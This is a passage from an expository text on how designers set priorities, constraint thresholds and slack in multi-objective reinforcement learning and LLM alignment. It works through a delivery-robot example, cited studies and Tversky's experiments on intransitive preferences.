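Developers of language models face a similar choice when a request is risky. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to weighted sums because a high helpfulness score can hide a serious safety violation. They recommend lexicographic or constrained methods where hard priorities apply. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) present Self-Priority Alignment, a training method of this kind that puts harmlessness or honesty before helpfulness.

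The model writes several answers to each prompt and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness. It then writes an improved answer based on all of them. The method discards the prompt unless the improved answer beats every earlier one on both scores, and also discards prompts whose scores vary too much or too little. It pairs up the remaining answers, preferring the more harmless answer or, if they tie on harmlessness, the more helpful one. It then trains the model to favour the preferred answers.

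The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, trained on 300 prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The other two datasets were not used in training.

| Test prompts | Harmlessness before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 9.62 → 9.90 | 5.23 → 7.14 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 9.07 → 9.80 | 4.99 → 6.35 |
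| WildGuard | 8.22 → 9.29 | 6.11 → 5.26 |

Harmlessness rose on all three, while helpfulness fell on WildGuard, as a strict order permits. The gains on both scores are weak evidence for the order because the improved answer beats the others on both, so any pair that includes it would have the same winner if helpfulness came first. The order matters only for pairs of earlier answers where one is more harmless and the other more helpful.

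The training formula also weakens the priority order in those pairs. It adds each answer's two scores and gives a pair more influence the further apart the totals are. If the safer answer scores 4 points higher on harmlessness and 4 points lower on helpfulness, the totals are equal and the pair has no influence. One point of harmlessness therefore counts the same as one point of helpfulness in setting a pair's influence.

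The evaluation also uses an exchange rate. Huang and colleagues compare their method with others using a weighted average in which harmlessness counts 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. A variant of the method with a different training formula scored 9.96 for harmlessness and 5.80 for helpfulness on SafeRLHF, while the full method scored 9.90 and 7.14. A strict order that puts harmlessness first ranks the variant higher. The weighted average ranks the full method higher unless harmlessness counts more than about 22 times as much as helpfulness. Huang and colleagues describe the full method as having the best trade-off, but a strict order doesn't allow trade-offs between the two scores.

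Their definition of the goal is also looser than a strict order. The model should be as helpful as possible once harmlessness has reached an "optimal or acceptable threshold". If the threshold is the best achievable level, the order is strict, but if it is an acceptable level, someone has to set it. The whole-number scores have a similar effect in training, because helpfulness decides between any two answers with the same harmlessness score. On a scale from 1 to 100, fewer answers would tie, so helpfulness would decide fewer pairs.

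## Setting constraint and probability thresholds

A threshold divides the results on an objective into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The delivery company might accept at most 10 collisions per 1,000 shifts and then choose the policy that makes the most deliveries within that limit. It wouldn't have to decide how many deliveries a collision is worth, but it would still have to choose the limit of 10.

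### Limits, clipped values and probabilities

Researchers call a Markov decision process with limits of this kind a constrained Markov decision process. A policy may not exceed the collision limit, however many deliveries it makes. Policy C, with exactly 10 collisions, meets the limit just as fully as policy A, with 1.

The thresholded lexicographic order, which clips each value at its threshold, also selects C when collisions come first with a threshold of 10. If the company stops counting deliveries beyond 30, this second threshold also changes the choice, from C to B, because the two then tie on both objectives and B uses less energy.

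Clipping also causes problems for learning algorithms. The usual method for these orders, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, estimates the future reward from each action in each state and compares it with the threshold. Tercan and Prabhu report that it can't account for rewards the agent has already received. If a robot needs 30 deliveries in a shift and has made 25, it needs only 5 more, but the algorithm still compares the deliveries it expects in the rest of the shift with 30. Tercan and Prabhu also note that the equation behind ordinary Q-learning doesn't hold for these orders, so the method loses the usual guarantee of finding an optimal policy.

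A designer can also require the policy to satisfy a temporal logic formula φ with at least some probability p:

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\varphi) \ge p.$$

Let φ be "no collision occurs during the shift". If no shift has more than one collision, only A, B and C satisfy φ with probability at least 0.99, and C makes the most deliveries of the three. This probability requirement is also a limit on an expected value, because the probability of φ equals the expected value of a reward of 1 for runs that satisfy φ and 0 for all others. The designer has to choose both φ and the probability threshold p.

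### The price that a limit implies

Collision limits of 1, 5, 10 and 40 per 1,000 shifts select A, B, C and D, so the company can obtain any policy on the front by choosing the limit. In general, a designer can select any policy π on a Pareto front by setting the limits on all objectives but one to π's own results. A policy that met those limits and did better on the remaining objective would dominate π, but no policy dominates one on the front.

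Each limit also corresponds to a price. Let n(π) be a policy's deliveries per shift, c(π) its collisions per 1,000 shifts and d the limit on collisions. The Lagrangian charges a price λ ≥ 0, called the Lagrange multiplier, for each collision above the limit and credits the same amount for each collision below it:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = n(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Suppose that π* maximises L for some λ and has exactly d collisions. For any policy π within the limit, c(π) − d is zero or negative, so

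$$n(\pi) \le L(\pi, \lambda) \le L(\pi^*, \lambda) = n(\pi^*).$$

No complying policy makes more deliveries than π*, so the limit d and the price λ lead to the same choice.

With energy left out, B has the highest weighted sum when one collision counts as much as 800 to 2,500 deliveries. A limit of 5 therefore implies a weight in this range, or a λ between 0.8 and 2.5 deliveries per shift for each extra collision per 1,000 shifts. The table gives the implied weight for every possible limit.

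| Limit on collisions per 1,000 shifts | Choice | Implied price in deliveries per collision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None complies | – |
| From 1 to just under 5 | A | Above 2,500 |
| From 5 to just under 10 | B | 800 to 2,500 |
| From 10 to just under 40 | C | 200 to 800 |
| 40 or more | D | Below 200 |

The company can use these trade-off rates to check a limit it has already set. If it set the limit at 10 because 10 is a round number, it would learn that it is accepting an extra collision for as few as 800 extra deliveries, the trade-off in moving from B to C.

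A limit on collisions and an exchange rate between deliveries and collisions behave differently when the options change. Suppose an engineer raises C's deliveries from 34 to 38. A limit of 5 collisions still selects B, but the lowest exchange rate that justifies B doubles to 1,600 deliveries per collision. A company that had fixed the rate at 1,000 would switch from B to C and double its collisions. The limit caps collisions no matter how many deliveries are lost, which is sensible if it comes from a permit or a law. It is harder to defend if the company based it on what the old policies could achieve.

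With several limits, each one implies a rate for trading deliveries against the quantity it limits, and that rate is zero for a limit that doesn't affect the choice. If the company allows 10 collisions and 8 kWh, the chosen option, C, uses only 7 kWh. The specification therefore implies that the company would give up no deliveries to save energy, even though it may care about its electricity bill.

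Some limits select a policy that no weighted sum can select. For example, a limit of 10 collisions selects the variant of C with 31 deliveries. If the company may choose a policy at random for each shift, it can run B on six sevenths of the shifts and D on the rest. On average, this gives exactly 10 collisions and about 31.4 deliveries, slightly better than the variant of C.

### When the price doesn't determine the policy

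Randomising between two policies also makes it possible to meet exactly a limit that falls between them. With the original figures and a limit of 7.5 collisions, the best choice is the even mixture of B and C, with 32 deliveries. The penalty per collision is then exactly 800 deliveries, or λ = 0.8. With this penalty, B, C and every mixture of them score 26 before the constant for the limit is added. Planning software given only the penalty could therefore return C, which breaks the limit, or B, which makes 2 fewer deliveries than the limit allows.

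*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the same difficulty in a single task with two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay or move right, and in the right state it can only stay. There are two rewards, and the second must have an expected value of at least zero.

| Action | Main reward | Constrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
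| Stay right | 1 | 1 |

The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts. Let β be the probability that the agent starts on the left, and p the probability that it stays there if it does. The two expected values are

$$V_0 = 1 - \beta p, \qquad V_1 = 1 - 2\beta + \beta p.$$

The main reward falls as p rises, so the agent should stay only as often as the constraint requires. For β above one half, this gives

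$$p^* = \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}.$$

If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, the best policy has to randomise, because always moving would break the constraint and always staying would yield an expected main reward of only 0.2. The agent should stay with probability 0.75, which raises the expected main reward to 0.4.

It also depends on where the agent might have started. At β = 0.6 the agent should stay with probability one third, and at β = 1 it should never move. The risk an agent takes in the left state therefore depends on how often other runs begin on the right, because those runs earn a surplus on the constrained reward that offsets the violations on the left. If the constrained reward stood for pedestrians' safety, people at a dangerous crossing would face more risk because the robot started more of its shifts in a quiet park. A designer who objects to this needs a separate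 limit for each starting place.

The multiplier in this example is 1, so the combined reward for moving right is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for staying, and every value of p gets the same score. An agent that maximises this sum could move every time and break the constraint. The blog post concludes that solving for the optimal multiplier and then treating the task as an ordinary single-reward problem doesn't work.

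Algorithms that adjust the multiplier and the policy together can still succeed, but the relative speed of the adjustments matters. The post simulates a choice between two actions in which the agent should take the first, unrewarded one exactly half of the time. The policy settles at one half when the multiplier adapts quickly and the policy slowly, but it keeps swinging between always and never taking that action when the speeds are reversed. According to the post, most published algorithms with two speeds adapt the policy faster than the multiplier.

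Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that a multiplier reacts only after the agent has broken a limit. Their method charges a price before that point. If m is the margin left before the limit and τ a constant that the designer chooses, the price is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\tau m},$$

so halving the margin doubles the price, up to a maximum of τ. In four simulated walking tasks, the trained agents' average costs came to between 94% and 96% of the limit. The designer gets a stricter limit than the one in the specification, and τ affects by how much.

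### How researchers choose cost limits

*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study agents that must stay safe while they learn, and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing algorithms. Such experiments need a cost limit for every task, which researchers usually choose to make the comparison informative.

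Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set higher cost limits for harder tasks, reasoning that a loose limit has no effect on an easy task and a tight one makes a hard task impossible. They used tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a related benchmark. In three of them a simulated body has to run without speeding, and each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. In the others a robot has to reach a goal, push a box or press a button, and each collision adds 1. They then repeated the experiment with a cost limit of 20 for every task. The table shows the average returns of a standard algorithm that knows the true costs and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier.

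| Task | Task-specific limit | Return with that limit | Return with a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Li and colleagues describe the returns on Push and Button as having fallen to near zero, but their figures show smaller, though still severe, drops of 62% and 71%. On the running tasks, quadrupling the permitted cost raised returns by at most 7%. The same limit can therefore reduce returns by very different amounts on different tasks, so a designer who copies it from one task to another changes the trade-off.

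These limits make sense for comparing algorithms, but they don't come from any judgment about how many collisions are acceptable, and a harder task doesn't justify more collisions. A company that used a benchmark's limit for a real robot would need a separate reason for it.

Yang and colleagues instead trained an agent without any constraint and set the limit at half its measured cost. This gave limits of 250 for Hopper, 333 for Walker2d, 450 for HalfCheetah and 465 for Ant. This rule adapts the limit to the task, but someone has to choose the fraction, and the result depends on how unsafely the unconstrained agent behaves.

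For the delivery robot, the unconstrained choice is D with 40 collisions, so the limit would be 20 and the company would get C. Using an eighth instead of a half would give a limit of 5 and policy B. If an engineer added a policy with 90 collisions and 41 deliveries, it would become the unconstrained choice and raise the half limit to 45. The company would then switch from C to D, although neither policy has changed. A fixed limit doesn't have this problem. Limits relative to the best achievable safety, which are a form of slack, also depend on the available policies.

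### Limits that an algorithm estimates

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers an agent that doesn't know its thresholds in advance, such as a self-driving car in a foreign country or a system that assigns doses of a new drug. At every step the agent receives a noisy reading of the threshold. It averages the readings from recent episodes and calculates a margin of error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. A pessimistic version of the method tightens the estimated threshold by this margin, and an optimistic version loosens it. If the company's estimate is 8 collisions with a margin of 3, the pessimistic threshold of 5 selects B and the optimistic threshold of 11 selects C.

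Zuo and He prove that both the lost reward and the total violation grow no faster than about the square root of the number of episodes, so the averages per episode shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that readings of the threshold are right on average. That is plausible for a speed limit on a road sign, but the company can't measure the streets to find out how many collisions are acceptable.

A designer can also use people's judgements instead of specifying costs and a limit. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) train an agent that knows neither the cost of each event nor the limit. People label whole runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and a model learns from these labels how much each step reduces the chance that a run is still acceptable. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping the share of acceptable runs above a chosen level, which Low and colleagues set at 0.9. They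 point out that this level has no units, so a designer can set it without knowing how the labellers measure harm.

A required probability has no units, but it can still be set far too low. If people reject every shift with a collision, even D produces acceptable shifts 96% of the time. A required probability of 0.9 would select D, whereas 0.99 would select C. The method learns which runs people find acceptable, but the designer decides how often the agent may produce an unacceptable one.

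Li and colleagues also learn a limit from judgments. In their robot experiments, a program that knew the true costs supplied these judgments. They found that a standard preference model underestimates the average cost because it handles rare but very costly episodes badly. An agent that relied on this model reached a true cost of 27.0 on the Goal task, where the limit was 20, and 50.8 on the Button task, where it was 40. To correct this, they push the predicted cost of each unsafe episode above a margin δ instead of just above zero. On Goal, the true cost was 28.1 with δ = 0, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2.

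The margin δ therefore works like a second safety limit. Li and colleagues preferred the value 1 partly because it gave the closest match to the true costs, but a designer who has to learn the limit wouldn't know those costs. Their full method reduces this problem by adjusting δ during later training until the predicted share of unsafe episodes agrees with the labels.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates thresholds for filters on a language model's answers. The first filter might withhold answers with high unsafety scores, and the second might ask for a new answer if the original is too uniform. The filters act in order of priority, and the provider sets a budget for the cost of each response. If the only cost is the share of answers refused and the budget is 5%, the algorithm sets the first threshold so that the filter withholds the 5% of answers with the highest unsafety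 scores. It then sets the next threshold using the remaining answers.

With enough data, Joshi and colleagues can guarantee that costs use up almost all of each budget without exceeding it on average. But in this example the provider has decided how many refusals it will accept without deciding how much harm to allow. If 8% of the answers are dangerous, at least 3% get through, and if only 1% are dangerous, most refusals are unnecessary.

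### Strict priority when every act carries some risk

A strict priority order needs no limit, but it lets even the smallest difference in risk decide the choice. Philosophers have discussed the same problem for moral theories that give some reasons absolute priority over others, such as a theory that forbids killing an innocent person no matter how many people it would save.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the problem of setting a probability threshold in 2006, with the example of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not intend the deaths. A theory that forbids killing the innocent needs a standard for how sure the shooter must be that the skier is guilty. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the ban applies in almost every case, because people can hardly ever be certain of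 guilt. A natural answer is to permit shooting when the chance of innocence is below some threshold.

Jackson and Smith then add a second skier on another slope. Each skier's chance of being innocent may be just below the threshold, while the chance that at least one is innocent is above it. The theory then permits each shot but forbids taking both.

The same arithmetic applies to a robot. If each of m independent trips has a probability q of a collision, the probability of at least one is

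$$1 - (1 - q)^m.$$

Suppose the company permits any trip with a risk of at most 1%. A trip with a risk of 0.9% passes, but two such trips together have a risk of about 1.8%, and 70 have a risk of 47%.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with absolute priorities risk a different problem depending on where they set the probability threshold. A priority that applies only to certain harm is almost always irrelevant to decisions. One that applies to any possible harm is absurdly demanding, because it forbids nearly everything. One that starts at a probability in between can permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair (the skier problem).

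In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends theories that prohibit certain acts no matter how much good they would do. He argues that the debate has conflated several types of these theories, and he proves possibility and impossibility results that distinguish them. An objection that defeats one type may therefore not apply to another.

One reply is to apply the threshold to a whole plan instead of each act. The company would then compare the 47% with its limit and forbid the 70 trips as a group. But it would have to decide what belongs to the plan. After 69 trips without a collision, the last trip has the same 0.9% risk as the first, and it seems strange to forbid it because the earlier trips were risky. If the company runs a thousand robots, it also has to decide whether all their trips count as one plan.

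The paradox is more troubling for a moral theory than for the company, because the theory treats the threshold as the boundary between right and wrong and so needs a principled reason for setting it at 1%. The company can calculate its total risk and change the limit if it doesn't like the result, but it still has to specify the period the limit covers.

### Limits per step, per shift and per lifetime

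Suppose the company requires at least a 99% probability of no collisions. If shifts are independent and none has more than one collision, the choice depends on how many shifts the requirement covers.

| Period without a collision | Policies with at least 99% | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 shift | A, B, C | C |
| 2 shifts | A, B | B |
| 3 to 10 shifts | A | A |
| 11 shifts or more | None | None |

The 99% figure is the same in every row. Over 300 shifts, about a year's work, even A has only a 74% chance of avoiding collisions, so a company that wanted a yearly guarantee would have to accept a probability much lower than 99%.

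A limit can also apply to each step. If a shift has 1,000 steps, a limit of 0.001% per step keeps the risk per shift just under 1%. But it forbids a policy whose only risk is 0.1% at one road crossing, even though this policy is as safe as A over the whole shift. It also permits a policy with a risk of 0.001% at every step, which is about ten times as dangerous as A over the shift. Per-step limits make sense when no single moment should be very dangerous, for example because the person at the crossing bears all the risk.

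Limits on the expected number of collisions don't depend on the period in this way, because expected values add across shifts. A limit of 0.01 expected collisions per shift is the same requirement as a limit of 10 per 1,000 shifts. With discounting, a late collision counts less toward the limit than an early one.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a limit on the expected cost of a run does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones with the same average. Suppose one robot drives too close to pedestrians for 5 scattered steps in every shift, and another does so for 500 consecutive steps in one shift out of 100. Both average 5 unsafe steps per shift.

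Eckel and colleagues propose to measure the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each run and take the average. This gives 1 for the first robot and 5 for the second. The measure is useful if long lapses are worse than short ones, but it ignores how many separate lapses there are. A robot with 50 isolated unsafe steps per shift would also score 1. A company worried about both the length and the number of lapses would need two limits.

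### When no policy meets every threshold

A designer who sets several limits before training may find that no policy meets them all, in which case the constrained problem has no solution. Suppose the company wants at most 5 collisions, at least 30 deliveries and at most 4.5 kWh. Policy A makes too few deliveries, policy B uses too much energy, and the other policies have too many collisions.

Finding out whether a solution exists can itself be difficult. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that, with a common discount factor, the problem reduces to a system of linear inequalities if policies may randomise, which computers can usually solve efficiently, but is NP-hard if policies must be deterministic.

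The proof uses the old problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. An agent moves through the network and receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves its starting point. With N points and a discount factor γ, a complete round trip repeated forever earns

$$1 + \gamma^N + \gamma^{2N} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^N}.$$

Two limits can force the total to equal this value. A deterministic policy meets both limits only if it follows such a round trip, so an efficient test for whether any deterministic policy can meet them would also solve the network problem.

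If the thresholds have priorities, Tercan and Prabhu suggest finding the largest number k such that some policy meets the k most important ones together. The designer can start with the first threshold and add the others one at a time until no policy meets them all, which requires solving at most one constrained problem per objective. If the robot's deliveries rank above its energy use, the company gets B, which misses the energy target by 0.5 kWh. If energy use ranks higher, it gets A, which misses the delivery target by 10. The rank of the collision limit doesn't matter here, because A and B both meet it.

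Tercan and Prabhu contrast this with an earlier method that drops the most violated constraints first, regardless of priority. Finding the most violated constraint requires comparing violations in different units. B exceeds its energy limit by 11% and A falls short of its delivery target by 33%, so the company would choose B if it compared percentages. If it compared raw numbers, with energy in watt-hours, B's excess would be 500 and A's shortfall 10, so it would choose A. A rule for handling failed limits can therefore bring back the exchange rate that the limits were meant to avoid.

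Algorithms that adjust multipliers make this choice without anyone specifying it. If the only limit is half a collision per 1,000 shifts, every policy breaks it, so the multiplier keeps rising until collisions outweigh everything else and the robot uses A. With two incompatible limits, both multipliers keep rising, at speeds that depend on the size of each violation, its units and the software's step size. The ratio of the multipliers becomes the exchange rate. A designer can avoid this by checking before training that the limits are compatible, or by stating in advance which one to relax.

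## Setting slack: how much of a higher objective may be given up

The designer has to decide how much of each objective the agent may give up for the sake of the objectives below it. This slack can always be met because the designer measures it from the best result that the available policies achieve, whereas a limit may be impossible to meet.

### The slack procedure

The planner finds the best achievable value of objective 1, keeps the policies that fall short of it by at most the slack $\delta_1$, finds the best value of objective 2 among those, and so on down the list. The last objective needs no slack because nothing ranks below it.

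Suppose the delivery company puts collisions first and deliveries second, and leaves out energy use. Policy A has the lowest collision rate, at 1 per 1,000 shifts.

| Slack in collisions per 1,000 shifts | Policies within the slack | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 4 | A | A |
| 4 to just under 9 | A, B | B |
| 9 to just under 39 | A, B, C, and E from 14 | C |
| 39 or more | All | D |

If the company adds energy use as a third objective, it also needs a slack on deliveries. With a collision slack of 9, policies A, B and C remain, and the best of them makes 34 deliveries. A delivery slack of 4 then keeps B and C, and the company chooses B because it uses less energy.

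The two slacks interact. With a delivery slack of 10 and a collision slack of 4, the company gets A, since B's 30 deliveries set the minimum at 20 and A uses the least energy. Raising the collision slack to 9 allows C, whose 34 deliveries raise the minimum to 24. That rules out A, so the company gets B and uses more energy than before. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein point out in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that a larger slack on the highest objective can worsen the result on the lowest one in this way.

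### How slack differs from a threshold

Once the planner knows the best value of the higher objective, a slack is equivalent to a limit on that objective. A slack of 4 collisions above A's figure is a limit of 5, and both imply the same trade-off between collisions and the lower objective. Miura and colleagues use this equivalence to solve slack problems as a series of constrained problems, where each solution sets a limit for the next problem.

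Unlike a fixed threshold, a slack adjusts when the best achievable value changes. Tercan and Prabhu contrast two travel-time rules, a slack of "at most 20% slower than the fastest route" and a threshold of "within 30 minutes". If the fastest route takes 20 minutes, the slack allows 24. If roadworks raise the fastest time to 35 minutes, the slack allows 42, but no route meets the threshold. If a new road cuts the fastest time to 10 minutes, the slack allows only 12, but the threshold still accepts a 30-minute route, which takes three times as long as the fastest.

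Slack problems have a solution because the best policy for the objectives already considered always stays within the slack. Miura and colleagues prove this for tasks where an agent must reach a goal, provided that some policy is certain to reach it and that any policy that might not reach it has an infinite cost on the top objective. They consider slack easier to specify when a designer has no clear budget for each cost. A company whose permit caps collisions already has such a budget and doesn't need slack.

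The disadvantage of slack is menu dependence, which means that adding or removing an unchosen policy can change the choice between two others. With a slack of 5 collisions, the company may use any policy with up to 6, so it picks B. Suppose it then deletes A, which it wasn't using. B now has the fewest collisions, so the limit rises to 10 and the company switches to C, which has twice as many collisions as B.

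Adding a policy can have the opposite effect. If the company counts "stay in the depot" as a policy, which causes no collisions and makes no deliveries, a slack of 4 selects A instead of B. The company must therefore decide which policies count as available, and whether those include policies nobody would consider using.

Menu dependence makes sense for travel time, because a passenger who accepts a 42-minute trip during roadworks may reasonably object to the same trip when the roads are clear. It is harder to defend for collisions, because a pedestrian's injury is no less serious when the company has deleted its safest policy.

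A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the reference point. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) does this in a method where a person rearranges a room so that a robot does less damage. The method measures the robot's loss from its best result in the original room, even after the furniture has moved. The slack then sets a fixed threshold, and the method rejects any arrangement in which the robot cannot meet it.

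### Absolute and relative slack

A designer can state slack as an absolute amount, such as 10 seconds, or as a share of the best value, such as 20%. An absolute slack doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set, but the designer has to convert it when the unit changes. The choice of unit matters when the same number is used for several objectives. In a simulated car race, Miura and colleagues used the same slack for the time to the finish and for a penalty for changing velocity. If they had doubled the penalty for each change, the same slack would have allowed half as many extra changes.

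A relative slack depends on where zero is set, though not on the unit. Suppose the company puts energy first and deliveries second, with a slack of 25% on energy. A uses 4 kWh, the lowest amount, and B uses 5. The limit is then 5 kWh, and the choice is B. Now suppose an idle robot uses 3 kWh per shift and the company counts only the energy above that. A uses 1 kWh and B uses 2, so the limit is 1.25 kWh and the choice is A. With an absolute slack of 1 kWh, the choice is B in both cases.

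Percentages are also misleading when the best value is close to zero. If collisions are the first objective, the company needs a relative slack of 400% to get B and 900% to get C. If the best policy had no collisions, no percentage would allow any. The company could instead measure the share of shifts without a collision, which is 99.9% for A and 99% for C if no shift has more than one. A relative slack of 1% on that measure selects C. A figure such as "1% slack on safety" is therefore meaningless until the designer names the measure.

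### Slack for the whole task and slack per decision

The procedure above compares complete policies, of which a long task may have far too many to list. Wray and colleagues therefore apply slack to each decision. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the value on objective i of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Their planner keeps the actions that satisfy

$$\max_{a'} Q_i(s, a') - Q_i(s, a) \le \eta_i,$$

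where $\eta_i$ is the slack per decision, and lets the next objective choose among them.

Small losses at every step add up. In the worst case the agent loses η at each decision, and the total is

$$\eta + \gamma \eta + \gamma^2 \eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1 - \gamma}.$$

To keep the total within δ, Wray and colleagues set $\eta = (1 - \gamma)\,\delta$. For δ = 10, this gives a slack of 0.1 per decision when γ = 0.99 and 1 when γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, η approaches 0, so the slack per decision depends on the discount factor as well as on δ.

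This bound is safe but often far too strict. Suppose travel time is the first objective, and a single detour at the start of a trip adds 5 minutes, after discounting, but keeps the robot out of a crowded market. A slack of 10 minutes for the whole trip permits the detour, but a slack of 0.1 minutes per decision forbids it, however much harm it would prevent. Miura and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that policies found with per-decision slack can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

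Allowing 10 minutes per decision would permit the detour, but the guaranteed limit on the total loss would then be 1,000 minutes. Tercan and Prabhu think the slacks that preserve the guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. Wray and colleagues themselves say that a designer may relax the bound. A designer who does so has to find a per-decision slack by experiment, without knowing in advance how much the agent will give up over the whole task.

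*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the policy for each task to stay close to optimal for the task ranked above it. The paper describes computing the sets of permitted policies as impractical, so its method instead builds the priorities into the values that the agent learns.

Slack for the whole task often works best if the agent may randomise. Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3 on the first objective, an agent that can't randomise must take the upper path. An agent that takes the lower path with probability 0.3 has an expected first cost of 0.3, which uses all the slack, and lowers its expected second cost from 1 to 0.7.

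Miura and colleagues compared per-decision slack with whole-task slack in simulations. In one, a vehicle had to rescue a survivor quickly, with fuel as the second objective. As they increased the per-decision slack, time and fuel changed in sudden jumps. With randomised policies and whole-task slack, the balance shifted more gradually, which makes the slack easier to tune. On one racetrack, the per-decision method didn't give up any time for the other objectives, although its results on those objectives were not much worse than the whole-task method's.

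### Why slack doesn't work pair by pair

To apply slack without first finding the best policy, a company could compare policies two at a time. From each pair, it would take the safer policy if their collision rates differ by more than 5 per 1,000 shifts, and otherwise the one with more deliveries.

- A and B differ by 4 collisions, so B wins on deliveries.
- B and C differ by 5, so C wins on deliveries.
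- A and C differ by 9, so A wins on safety.

B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, so the rule has no winner among the three. This happens because differences too small to count individually can add up to one large enough to count.

The slack procedure avoids this by measuring every policy from the same best value. With all five policies available and a slack of 5, it selects B. But when only two of A, B and C are available, it makes the same choice as the pairwise rule. No transitive ranking can produce the resulting three choices, so the cycle and the menu dependence have the same source.

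The distinction matters when a company updates its policy step by step. If it compares each new proposal only with the policy in use, it could move from A to B and then from B to C, ending with ten times as many collisions as it started with, even though neither step breaks the rule of at most 5 extra collisions. If someone then proposed A again, the company would switch back and could repeat the cycle.

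The psychologist Amos Tversky, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), described an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer picks the one with more experience. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder and looked for people whose choices followed it.

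The first experiment used five gambles. The chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose neighbouring gambles by the prize and distant ones by the chance of winning. In a preliminary test, 8 of 18 Harvard students did so. These 8 returned for five weekly sessions and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times.

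Six of the eight students had intransitive majority choices, and Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five. One student preferred the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of the choices between the two extremes.

In the second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. For the 15 students who passed a screening test, he estimated how large a difference in ability each treated as significant. These students then compared five new applicants whose scores were spaced to produce cycles. Choices were intransitive in 30.7% of the sets of three applicants. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%, and the threshold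 rule predicted 30.2%.

None of the students in the second experiment had noticed that their preferences were intransitive, and a few firmly denied it. One of them attributed the intransitivity to a mistake, but called the rule a reasonable way to choose after Tversky explained it. A designer could just as easily adopt a pairwise slack without noticing the cycle it creates.

Researchers still disagree about how strong this evidence is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that there is no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) note that a corrected version of Tversky's test rejected transitivity for only one of the eight students in his first experiment. Their own analysis with newer methods puts the number at three. Across that experiment and four replications,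 they found strong support for an intransitive model in 41 of 116 participants, although they had no detailed data for 26 of the others.

The threshold rule may not be the reason for the cycles. Ranyard and colleagues found that a model in which people weigh differences in prize and probability against each other explained the choices of five of Tversky's students better than the threshold rule did, and those of one student worse. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices between gambles fit any rule of this type. This dispute doesn't affect the delivery company example, because the company's cycle follows from the rule and the figures for A, B and C.

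Making the threshold less abrupt doesn't generally restore transitivity. The company could transform the difference on each objective with an increasing function, so that small differences count for little and large ones for a lot, and add up the results. Tversky proves that with three or more objectives, such a rule is guaranteed to be transitive only if every function is linear. The rule is then a weighted sum, which has exchange rates between the objectives.

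### How researchers have chosen slack values

Published applications rarely base the slack on what users would accept. The 10-second slack in Wray and colleagues' driving example equals the time they assume a car loses at two intersections. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) keep each agent's performance on its own task within a given slack of the optimum.

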